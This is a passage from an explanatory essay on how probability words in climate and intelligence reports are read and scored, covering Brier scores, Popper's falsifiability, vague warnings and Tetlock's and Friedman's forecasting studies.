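| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence did not include numbers, the middle estimate for "very unlikely" was no lower than for "unlikely". If a scientist had used "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance, half of these readers would have thought of 33% or more. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because some volunteers may have lost track of which outcome they were judging. The researchers had rewritten some sentences to get enough examples of the negative terms, and several ended up with double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves are "very unlikely" not to become more frequent.

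A much larger study found the same pattern. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues surveyed people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group could consult the IPCC's table, and the other saw each term with its range beside it. Verma, Howgego and Padma report for SciDev.Net that 27% of the first group and 40% of the second understood the terms as the IPCC meant them. So most people gave answers that did not fit the official range even when it was printed in front of them. David Budescu, who led the study, suggested to SciDev.Net that people's own opinions of how likely the event was may have affected their answers. He adds in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) that printing the numbers also made the terms' meanings more alike across languages.

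Another remedy is to change the scale to suit its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new boundaries from what Americans said the IPCC's terms meant in daily use. When the team reanalysed answers from Australia and Britain, about 40% matched the new boundaries and 26% matched the IPCC's. Some of this gain comes from widening the bands at the ends, so that more answers fall within them. A wider "very unlikely" is also less informative, and the scientists who use it lose a way to distinguish a 3% chance from a 15% one. Budescu proposes printing a narrower range beside the word whenever the evidence supports one. The 2009 volunteers narrowed their own ranges when given narrower ones.

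### Scoring words that have agreed values

A scale can make forecasters accountable even if readers misunderstand it, because a scorer only needs to know what the forecaster meant. Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, had his analysts use terms that each had one fixed value. "Very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The analysts recorded these values in internal drafts but left them out of the finished reports. The psychologist David Mandel recalls in Policy Options that when he met Barnes, Barnes was already tracking how the forecasts turned out.

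Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. Experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether each event had happened. Of the forecasts, 94% were on the correct side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.24.

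The analysts were also too cautious. Events they rated as likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that more extreme values would have fitted the outcomes better, such as 90% instead of 75% and 10% instead of 25%. This change reduced the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from about 13 points to 5. They fitted and tested the new values on the same forecasts, so the improvement might be smaller for new ones, and they advised other agencies to study their own records before copying the adjustment. A manager could not have discovered the excess caution if "likely" had meant something different to each analyst.

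The good score covers only some of the division's forecasts. About 16% of its 2,315 unconditional forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, a fifth described the event too loosely for anyone to say clearly whether it had happened. To test how much the missing numbers might matter, Mandel and Barnes treated every "could" and "might" as 50%, which raised the Brier score to a still respectable 0.097. But no other forecasters answered the same questions, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from skill rather than easy questions. In a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, and these were again accurate but underconfident.

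Single values made the scoring simple, but the American scale uses ranges. If an analyst calls an event "unlikely" and it happens, her Brier score for that forecast could be anything from 0.30, if she meant 45%, to 0.64, if she meant 20%. The IPCC's "likely" is even vaguer because it sets only a minimum probability. A scorer could use the middle of each range, but would then give the same score to a forecaster who meant 21% and one who meant 44%. Heard reports that Friedman objects to such scales because they encourage analysts to keep their judgments vague, and wants a single percentage instead. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts.

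### Tiny probabilities and unlisted phrases

Official scales are least informative about rare disasters. "Remote chance" on the British yardstick covers everything from just above zero to about 5%. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the UK government's National Security Risk Assessment generally includes an event if the evidence suggests at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it in the next year. A 5% chance is 5,000 times as large, but the yardstick uses the same phrase for both. For a disaster that would kill a million people, a 1 in 100,000 annual chance implies an average of 10 deaths a year, while a 5% chance implies 50,000. The American scale has no term for chances below 1%. The IPCC's scale has one, but it covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million.

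Many common warnings also use phrases that none of the three scales defines. One is "cannot rule out", which fits any probability above zero. Another is "cannot be overlooked", used in the February draft of the Yugoslavia estimate. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who depart from the yardstick should explain what their wording means. American analysts must take any expression of likelihood from the official list, but one who writes "we cannot rule out an attack" could argue that this does not express a likelihood. Kent would have had her write "possible", with the agreed meaning that she could not estimate the odds. The modern scales have no equivalent, so an analyst who cannot choose a range has to use wording they do not define.

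Writers can also use a listed word without having the scale in mind. An experienced intelligence analyst estimates in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote and edited used the ICD 203 framework, which the analyst finds restrictive and cumbersome. The analyst writes that colleagues are "quite unlikely" to use it, defined in brackets as less than 30% of the time. "Quite unlikely" is not an official term, and 25% falls under "unlikely" on the official scale. Readers of an intelligence report therefore cannot be sure that "unlikely" was meant as 20% to 45% unless the report gives the range next to the word.

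## Why a vague warning escapes scoring

Few public figures define their risk terms on any probability scale, official or private. They can therefore decide what a warning meant after they know what happened, which makes it easier to claim they were right.

### Choosing the reading afterwards

Suppose a speaker says there is "a serious risk of X by 2030", where X is a clearly defined event. Listeners could reasonably take "serious risk" to mean 5%, 20% or 60%. Her Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, depends on which she meant.

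| Reading | Score if X happens | Score if X does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If X happens, she can say that she thought it more likely than not, and claim 0.16. If it does not, she can say that she meant a small chance worth guarding against, and claim 0.0025. When the true chance is 20%, she can expect a score of

0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.034

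A forecaster who knows the true chance and honestly says "20%" can expect

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

The vague speaker's score is less than a quarter of the honest forecaster's, although she may know nothing about X. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so no probability stated in advance could have an expected score below 0.16 here. She does better only because she uses the outcome to choose her forecast. A forecaster who knows an event's true chance can expect to beat her only if that chance is below about 0.3% or above about 84%.

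Someone could catch her by checking her calibration over many warnings. If she issues a hundred such warnings and 20 come true, she will have claimed 60% for those 20 and 5% for the other 80, so all of her 60% events will have happened and none of her 5% events. But few speakers issue a hundred comparable warnings, and one warning isn't enough to show the pattern.

A hostile critic can do the reverse and insist that she meant 5% if X happens and 60% if it does not. Her expected score is then 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50%. If she meant 20% all along, she cannot prove it.

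In *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from pseudo-science, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) called vague prediction a "typical soothsayer's trick". He wrote that astrologers could explain away any apparent failure because their prophecies were so vague. He thought observations could really support a theory only if people had agreed beforehand which results would refute it.

### Other ways out

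Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that high-status pundits have learned to appear to make risky predictions without doing so. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out its conditions, time frame and likelihood.

"Could" and "may" don't specify how likely an event is. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping Score?* (Tetlock, 2016) lists a range of 2% to 56% for "it could happen" and 9% to 64% for "it might happen". If the true chance is 20%, a speaker who picks a probability from the first range once the outcome is known can expect a score of about 0.039, almost as good as with "serious risk". She hardly needs to pick one, though, because "X could happen" remains true even if X never happens.

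A speaker can also leave the event undefined. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that Apple's iPhone would get "any significant market share". His probability was clear, since "no chance" means 0%. But Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* gives the iPhone's share as 42% of the US smartphone market and 6% of the global market for all mobile phones. Ballmer's Brier score is therefore 1, the worst possible, if he meant US smartphones, but arguably 0, the best possible, if he meant all mobile phones worldwide.

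Econlib (2015) gives examples of much tighter questions from a forecasting tournament in which Tetlock ran a team, such as whether an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China would kill more than ten people in the next month. Even careful questions can be hard to settle. Tim Minto, a participant, recalled in a comment on the article that for some questions, forecasters could not tell at the time whether the event had happened. One such question, about an attack in Saudi Arabia claimed by the Islamic State group, was settled only by later information.

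Forecasters often leave out the deadline innocently. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner call a forecast without a time frame absurd, but doubt that most people who make one are dishonest. The speaker and her audience share a rough idea of the period she means, but forget it as the years pass.

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, used coin tosses to explain why the missing deadline matters. Two heads in a row refute the claim that tails will immediately follow every heads. But no run of heads can refute the claim that tails will come sooner or later, because tails may still come on the next toss. Kent's briefing officer, who expected a longer runway "sooner or later", was safe from refutation for the same reason. Someone who says a disaster will never happen is in the opposite position, since one disaster would prove her wrong and no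 period of safety can prove her right. She can protect herself by saying it won't happen "any time soon".

The phrase "unless we act" sets a condition without defining it. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will fail unless its owners act. She hasn't said what would count as acting, so she can decide afterwards whether they did. She can say they did too little if the dam fails, or credit whatever they did if it stands, even if they only repaired a gate. Someone who plays down the danger by saying the dam is safe "as long as the owners run it properly" can avoid being proved wrong in the same way.

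A warning often needs a condition because it may lead people to prevent the event, as with American aid to Yugoslavia. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the myth in which an oracle's prophecy sets off the events that fulfil it. The engineer can allow for this effect by giving two probabilities. She might put the chance of failure by the end of next year at 30% if the owners do not lower the reservoir by two metres before March, and at 2% if they do. One of the two forecasts can then be scored whatever the owners decide.

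A speaker can combine all these escapes in a single sentence, such as "this technology could do serious damage unless we act", so that no outcome, at any date, would count against it.

### How much a claim rules out

Popper judged a theory by what it forbids. He noticed that followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain any behaviour as the result of feelings of inferiority. In their view, a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and a man who died trying to save the child needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper came to see it as a weakness that the theory always fitted, though this impressed Adler's admirers. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no such shift, as everybody before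 Einstein would have expected, they would have refuted the theory.

Popper used the word "content" for how much a claim says about the world, and argued that content grows as the claim's probability falls. One of his measures of content is

Ct(h) = 1 − p(h)

where h is the claim and p(h) is the probability that it is true, judged before any test. For one throw of a die, "a six will come up" has a probability of 1/6 and therefore a content of 5/6. "An even number will come up" has a content of 1/2. "A number from one to six will come up" is certain to be true and has a content of 0.

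The measure of a claim's content is the probability that the claim is false, so anyone who wants above all to be right should say as little as possible. Popper observed that palmists and soothsayers do something like this, making predictions so cautious and imprecise that they will very probably come true. But high content doesn't make a claim true. "All planets move in circles" has more content than "all planets move in ellipses" because it rules out more, but it is false. Popper valued claims that rule out a great deal and then survive serious attempts to refute them.

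The same measure can show how much a listener learns from a lower-bound phrase such as "not zero". Here h is a claim about the probability of X. Suppose, for illustration, that the listener starts by treating every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

| Claim about the chance of X | Values it rules out | p(h) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Exactly 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Above 1% | 0% to 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
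| Above 10% | 0% to 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Between 10% and 20% | Below 10% and above 20% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The figures depend on the listener's starting assumption, and Popper thought any numerical measure of this kind was partly arbitrary. Their order doesn't depend on that assumption, because anyone who accepts "between 10% and 20%" must also accept "above 10%", "above 1%" and "above zero". Each narrower claim rules out everything the broader ones do, and more.

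"Above 10%" and "below 5%" cannot be ordered this way, because neither implies the other. But on the listener's assumption, "below 5%" has a content of 0.95. Someone who plays down a danger by putting its chance below 5% therefore commits to much more than someone who warns that it is above 10%.

"Above zero" is precise but gives almost no information. It covers every probability greater than 0%, and statisticians commonly advise against giving 0% to anything that logic does not rule out, so the phrase applies to almost any disaster a person could name. "About 15%" is vaguer but more informative, because it rules out most of the scale. Asking what the speaker means is useful when the phrase is "serious risk", but a listener who hears "above zero" already knows what it means and needs to ask for a stronger claim.

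### What one outcome can prove

Stating a number does not by itself make a forecast refutable, because one outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Popper recognised that this was a serious problem for his own theory. Suppose a scientist claims that a coin is fair, and it then comes up heads twenty times in a row. A fair coin would do this only about once in a million attempts, but the result is still consistent with the claim. No finite number of tosses can contradict a statement about probability, so Popper concluded that such statements are not strictly falsifiable. Physicists still reject them when the results fit badly enough. Popper argued that they can do this only by deciding, as a methodological rule, to treat very improbable results as ruled out. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a similar principle that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin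 Cournot put forward in 1843.

Someone has to choose how improbable the results must be to reject a forecaster, preferably before seeing them. A limit of one in a thousand would be enough to reject the forecaster in the earlier example who gave 30% to each of a hundred events and saw sixty happen. But a forecaster could be rejected on a single forecast only if she gave less than 0.1% to something that happened or more than 99.9% to something that didn't.

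Even a strictly falsifiable claim may reveal little about the person who makes it. In an example from Olszewski and Sandroni, Alice wants to know which colours of ball are in an urn, and Bob says he has looked inside. If he says every colour is possible, no draw can prove him wrong. Alice therefore offers to pay him if he rules out a colour, with a fine if she then draws it.

Suppose there are ten colours. If Bob has looked and seen all ten, he can name the rarest, which has at most a one in ten chance of coming up. If he hasn't looked, he can name a colour at random, and his chance of a fine is also one in ten, whatever the urn contains. Any terms that an informed Bob would accept, whatever he saw, will therefore attract a bluffer too. A forecaster who took a real risk of being wrong, and was right, may therefore have known nothing. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that the problem persists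 even if Alice can collect data for ever, although they also construct a more complicated test that only an informed expert would agree to take.

### Forecasts of extinction

Human extinction, the subject of many warnings about AI, is the hardest case to score. It can happen only once, so nobody can check forecasts against a series of outcomes, and if it happens, nobody will be left to score them.

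This also means that the Brier score no longer rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a probability of p. Anyone who calculates her score in 2101 must be alive to do it, so extinction hasn't happened, the outcome is 0, and her score is p². She would get 0.01 for saying 10%, 0.0001 for 1%, and a perfect 0 for 0%. If she cared only about the score that someone could record, she would say 0%, however likely she thought extinction was.

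Survivors could score a forecast of a lesser catastrophe, but they might have to wait a long time. Sandy Sillman, an atmospheric scientist who competed in the same tournament as Minto, wrote in another comment on Econlib that any meaningful question about climate change would need at least ten years, and the tournament lasted four.

Replacing vague words with a number therefore doesn't always make a warning possible to score. If a scientist replaces "a serious risk of extinction" with "a 10% chance of extinction by 2100", no one will be able to judge from the outcome whether her probability was right, though the number is useful for other reasons.

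People can compare a numerical estimate with other people's numbers. If one researcher puts a risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, readers can see that they differ by a factor of a hundred and can look for the cause. If both call the risk "serious", they may disagree just as much without noticing, as the CIA's board did over Yugoslavia.

A critic can also check whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent with one another, without waiting for any outcome. Extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100, and extinction caused by AI cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes together. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance in each decade that humanity reaches, and a 20% chance over the next eighty years. The first figure implies a chance over eighty years of

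1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

At least one of her figures must be wrong. Consistent figures may be wrong too, but checking for consistency reveals some errors that no one could find in a warning of "serious risk".

Numbers also show how far a forecaster has changed her mind. If she says 5% in January and 10% in June, her odds have roughly doubled, from 1:19 to 1:9. She must have learned something that she considers about twice as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. Other people can then judge whether the evidence is that strong.

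Above all, people have to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster, whether or not anyone will ever score the forecast. Suppose that strengthening a dam would cost $10 million and remove all risk of a flood that would do $500 million of damage. If only the money matters, the work is worth doing when the chance of a flood is above 2%. The owners can decide if an engineer tells them the chance is 10%, but not if she tells them only that there is a "serious risk". She doesn't have to be exact. "Above 10%" would be enough for them to go ahead, but "above 1%" would not, because the true chance could still be on either side of 2%.

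## What happened when experts had to give numbers

A numerical forecast is useful only if the forecaster knows something about the subject. Until the 1980s, hardly anyone had checked whether political experts knew enough to give useful numbers. Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years testing this and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

### Tetlock's questions

The project grew out of the last years of the Cold War. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock, he watched political advisers make excuses for their wrong predictions around the time Mikhail Gorbachev rose to power. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Tetlock called this "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", an old phrase for a situation in which people learn nothing no matter what happens.

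Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They took part anonymously. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book on Jason Collins's blog, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. Each question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it, and economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes, so seven points meant 70%. Most questions looked one, three or five years ahead.

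Accounts of the study differ widely on its size. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote of some 28,000 predictions, and the article *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000. Other writers give 82,361, which counts every probability separately. Experts gave three probabilities for each question, so this figure represents about 27,450 answers.

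### Chimps, students and simple rules

Tetlock compared the experts with chance, represented by an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which amounts to giving each of the three outcomes a 33% probability. He also compared them with people forecasting outside their own field, Berkeley undergraduates, simple rules that predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models.

| Comparison | How the average expert did |
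|---|---|
| Berkeley undergraduates | Much better |
| Equal probabilities (the "chimp") | Slightly better |
| Experts from other fields | About the same |
| Rules that predicted more of the same | Slightly worse |
| Formal statistical models | Much worse |

Most people know only the second row, and usually in a harsher form. *Book Review* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, notes that people often cite the study as showing that top pundits are no more accurate than the chimp. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues have since written, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, that reviewers eager to call out false expertise exaggerated how badly the experts did. The experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation or outsiders to their field, but their forecasts were better than chance. The study also did not prove that forecasting more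 than five years ahead is futile, because it had no data on the question.

An expert can know more than the chimp and still get a similar score, because the score also depends on how confident she is. Suppose she picks the right outcome out of three half the time, much more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. If she always gives her favourite 80% and the others 10% each, her Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.38, which is worse than the chimp's 0.33. If she has the same knowledge but gives her favourite 50% and the others 25% each, she averages 0.31 and beats the chimp.

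The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's method also made the chimp's random guesses look too good. The questions were hard, and the three options already excluded silly answers, such as growth of a million per cent. Caplan argued that the experts would have beaten the chimp by more if some questions had been easy. This is a fair defence against the chimp, but it doesn't help much against the extrapolation rules, which did slightly better than the average expert on the same questions.

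### Foxes, hedgehogs and fame

The average also combined two kinds of expert with very different results. Tetlock named them after a line of Greek poetry quoted in an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and often called events certain or impossible, while foxes drew on many sources, doubted grand theories and were less sure of themselves. Tetlock and Gardner noticed that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" and foxes more likely to say "however".

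Hedgehogs, the experts who relied on one big idea, were much less accurate than random guessing would have been. Foxes, who drew on many ideas, beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rules, though not by much. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made little difference. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field, where they had the most material to defend their big idea.

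Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much an expert should change her confidence in a theory after seeing new evidence. LeCompte, in his chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that after a wrong forecast foxes moved 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs only 19%. If an expert should have cut her confidence from 80% to 57%, a typical fox would have cut it to about 67% and a typical hedgehog to 76%. After a correct forecast, foxes moved 60% of the prescribed amount, about the same as after a wrong one, but hedgehogs moved 80%, which means they learned mainly from success.

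Foxes also made errors, especially when they considered detailed scenarios. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%. When he split the question into scenarios involving election results, a referendum in Quebec and an economic downturn, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes, who could imagine each scenario a little too easily. Even after the foxes were made to adjust their figures to total 100%, their forecasts were less accurate than before and no better than the hedgehogs'. A detailed story may therefore make the event an expert warns of seem more likely to her, as well as to her audience.

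The experts who appeared most in the media tended to be the most overconfident. LeCompte adds that journalists preferred decisive, flamboyant hedgehogs to foxes who kept saying "however". Fame might also make people more confident, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, frequent television appearances are a poor guide to a forecaster's accuracy.

### What the experts said after a miss

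Because every question had defined outcomes and a deadline, Tetlock could go back to experts whose forecasts had failed and ask what had happened. LeCompte lists seven kinds of defence. The right-hand column below gives invented examples from an expert who was 90% sure that a president would lose office by December, but the president is still in office in January.

| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
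| The test was unfair | "I assumed the opposition would unite, and it didn't." |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the earthquake." |
| It almost happened | "He survived by two votes." |
| Only the timing was off | "He'll be gone by next summer." |
| Politics is unpredictable | "No one can forecast this sort of thing." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to prepare for a crisis that never comes." |
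| It was bad luck | "I did say there was a 10% chance he'd survive." |

Any of these defences can be true. The last is plainly correct about a single forecast, and a critic who rejects it makes what Tetlock calls the wrong-side-of-maybe error. But experts applied the defences very unevenly. They often said they had nearly been right, yet Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that almost none of them made the same allowance for rivals who had predicted something that didn't happen. Hedgehogs relied on the defences more than foxes did, especially after serious mistakes.

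Tetlock also tested the defences by changing the scoring to allow for them. He gave extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, adjusted for difficulty, and allowed for disputes about whether an event had really happened. None of these changes closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses, but they caught up only when the credit was implausibly large. Adjustments for the "right mistake" failed as well. That defence is the natural one for people who issue warnings, but it confuses the probability of a risk with the case for acting on it. An expert who thinks a 10% risk deserves urgent action can say 10% and argue for the action, without claiming 60%.

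Experts also misremembered their own forecasts. In *Everybody's an Expert*, his *New Yorker* review of Tetlock's book, Menand writes that once an event had happened, experts routinely got wrong the probability they had given it. According to LeCompte, they remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they were and their rivals' as less accurate. Tetlock could show this only because he had kept the original numbers.

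### Two forecasts nobody could score

Public forecasters rarely face such fixed questions. Examples in Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) include Steve Ballmer's remark about the iPhone and an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. In the November 2010 letter, a group of economists, investors and commentators urged Bernanke to drop a plan to buy $600 billion of government bonds. They warned that the purchases would "risk currency debasement and inflation", but the Federal Reserve went ahead.

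Consumer price inflation in the United States then rose to nearly 4% in 2011 and fell below 2% the following year. Most people would say the feared inflation didn't come. But the signatories had not said how much inflation they meant or when they expected it, and "risk" could mean almost any probability. When inflation passed 9% in 2022, a signatory could have claimed to have been right, although a pandemic and a war had come in between.

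| | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Bernanke | "Inflation", with no amount | None | "Risk" |
| Ballmer on the iPhone | "Significant market share", with no market or share | None | "No chance", so 0% |

The letter could have given a 40% chance that, if the purchases went ahead, annual inflation would exceed 5% in at least one month before the end of 2013. The purchases did go ahead, so anyone could have scored that forecast in January 2014.

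### The tournaments of 2011 to 2015

Tetlock's next project used questions of this kind on a large scale. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a series of forecasting tournaments between five research teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. One question, included in Mellers's slides in *Returns to Precision*, was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 May 2014. Another, from AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

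The Good Judgment Project also ran an experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour of online training in matters such as base rates and common biases. The training improved accuracy, and the improvement lasted. At the end of each year the researchers named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters". These people kept most of their advantage the following year, whereas people who had merely been lucky would have been expected to slip back towards the average.

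In a master class published as Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class II* (2015), Tetlock credited the team's success to good recruits, teamwork, training and an "extremizing algorithm", which pushed the group's average forecast towards 0% or 100%. The reason for this last step is that if ten people each hold a different clue and each says 70%, someone who had all ten clues would usually be more than 70% sure.

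The project's best-known claim, that superforecasters outperform professional intelligence analysts who have access to classified data, needs some correction. It appears in the publisher's description of *Superforecasting*, and others have put the margin at 30%. The research consultancy Arb reported in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that the 30% figure came from comparing the analysts' own prediction market, where they traded on the outcomes of questions, with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method of combining forecasts. That method drew on ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, and the researchers had picked it afterwards from about twenty. When both sides used a prediction market, they did about equally well. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. Much of the advantage therefore came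 from how the project combined its forecasts, and the comparison cannot show that a superforecaster knows more than an analyst.

### How much accuracy words throw away

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this story, then examines how much a reader loses by getting a phrase instead of a number, even when she understands exactly what range the phrase covers.

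To answer it, they took 888,328 forecasts from the tournaments, which 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category, as if the forecaster had been allowed only a few categories. The crudest version had two, to imitate analysts who write "we judge" that something will happen. Another had three, for low, moderate and high confidence. Two versions had seven, one with equal ranges and one with the unequal ranges of the current US intelligence standard, ICD 203. A forecast of 62% became 67.5% under ICD 203, 50% with three categories and 75% with two.

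They then calculated how much the Brier scores worsened on each question. The table gives the average increase across questions, with the median in brackets. The original scores are on the scale from 0 to 1.

| | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original average score | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Loss with ICD 203 terms | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
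| Loss with seven equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Loss with three categories | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Loss with two categories | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Most forecasters lose little accuracy when they use the seven official terms instead of numbers. The loss of less than 1% is statistically reliable but would seldom change a decision. An organisation that defines seven terms and gets its readers to understand them keeps nearly all of what an ordinary forecaster knows. Using only two or three categories loses much more accuracy, and is closer to how people talk when they call a risk "serious" or "low".

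Better forecasters lose more accuracy when their forecasts are rounded into categories. The largest average losses for superforecasters look implausible partly because their original scores were so close to zero. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. If rounding to two categories raises her forecast to 25%, her score becomes 0.0625, more than 150 times as high. Medians are less sensitive to such cases, but the median superforecaster score still more than doubled with only two categories.

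The results for small probabilities matter most for warnings of disaster. Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into seven equal categories and looked separately at forecasts in the lowest, from 0% to 14%. Rounding these forecasts made superforecasters' scores 32% worse at the median. It made the median score for forecasters as a whole 0.5% better, because many of them had been too sure that the event wouldn't happen. With a logarithmic score, which penalises misplaced certainty more heavily, the gain was 7.5%. So superforecasters add information when they distinguish a 2% risk from a 7% one, but ordinary forecasters may be adding noise.

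Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories each person could use before further detail stopped improving their accuracy. Superforecasters averaged about 11. Forecasters who could use more categories tended to have better scores, and to have answered more questions, had the training and worked in teams. Education, mathematical ability and thinking style made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for overall accuracy. This is evidence against Kent's division of his colleagues into poets and mathematicians, at least if it means that the poets couldn't learn.

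The method probably understates the harm vague language does in practice. It assumes that every reader places the phrase in the right range and takes the middle, which few readers of the IPCC's reports did even with the scale in front of them. Kennedy's mistake about "fair chance" would not show up in these figures. On the other hand, everyone in the tournaments gave numbers and the researchers only simulated the words, so they could not test whether people think differently, or more carefully, when they have to choose between "likely" and "very likely".

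### Overconfidence in numbers and in words

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman tested whether words help, this time with professionals. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending one of four defence colleges. They gave 63,130 judgments, mostly about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, so the results don't depend on who volunteered.

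The officials were far too confident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment less certain.

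They also tended to give too high a probability to whichever possibility the question named. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the Islamic State group had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they came to 110%. An official may likewise give a disaster a higher probability if she is asked only whether it could happen than if she is also asked about the alternatives.

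Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Friedman had some of them answer in the standard terms of US intelligence, because a common argument against numbers is that they encourage false confidence. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time.

Friedman gave a random group of officials a reading, about two minutes long, on how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of the others, almost entirely because they became more cautious. They would still have done better by saying 50% every time.

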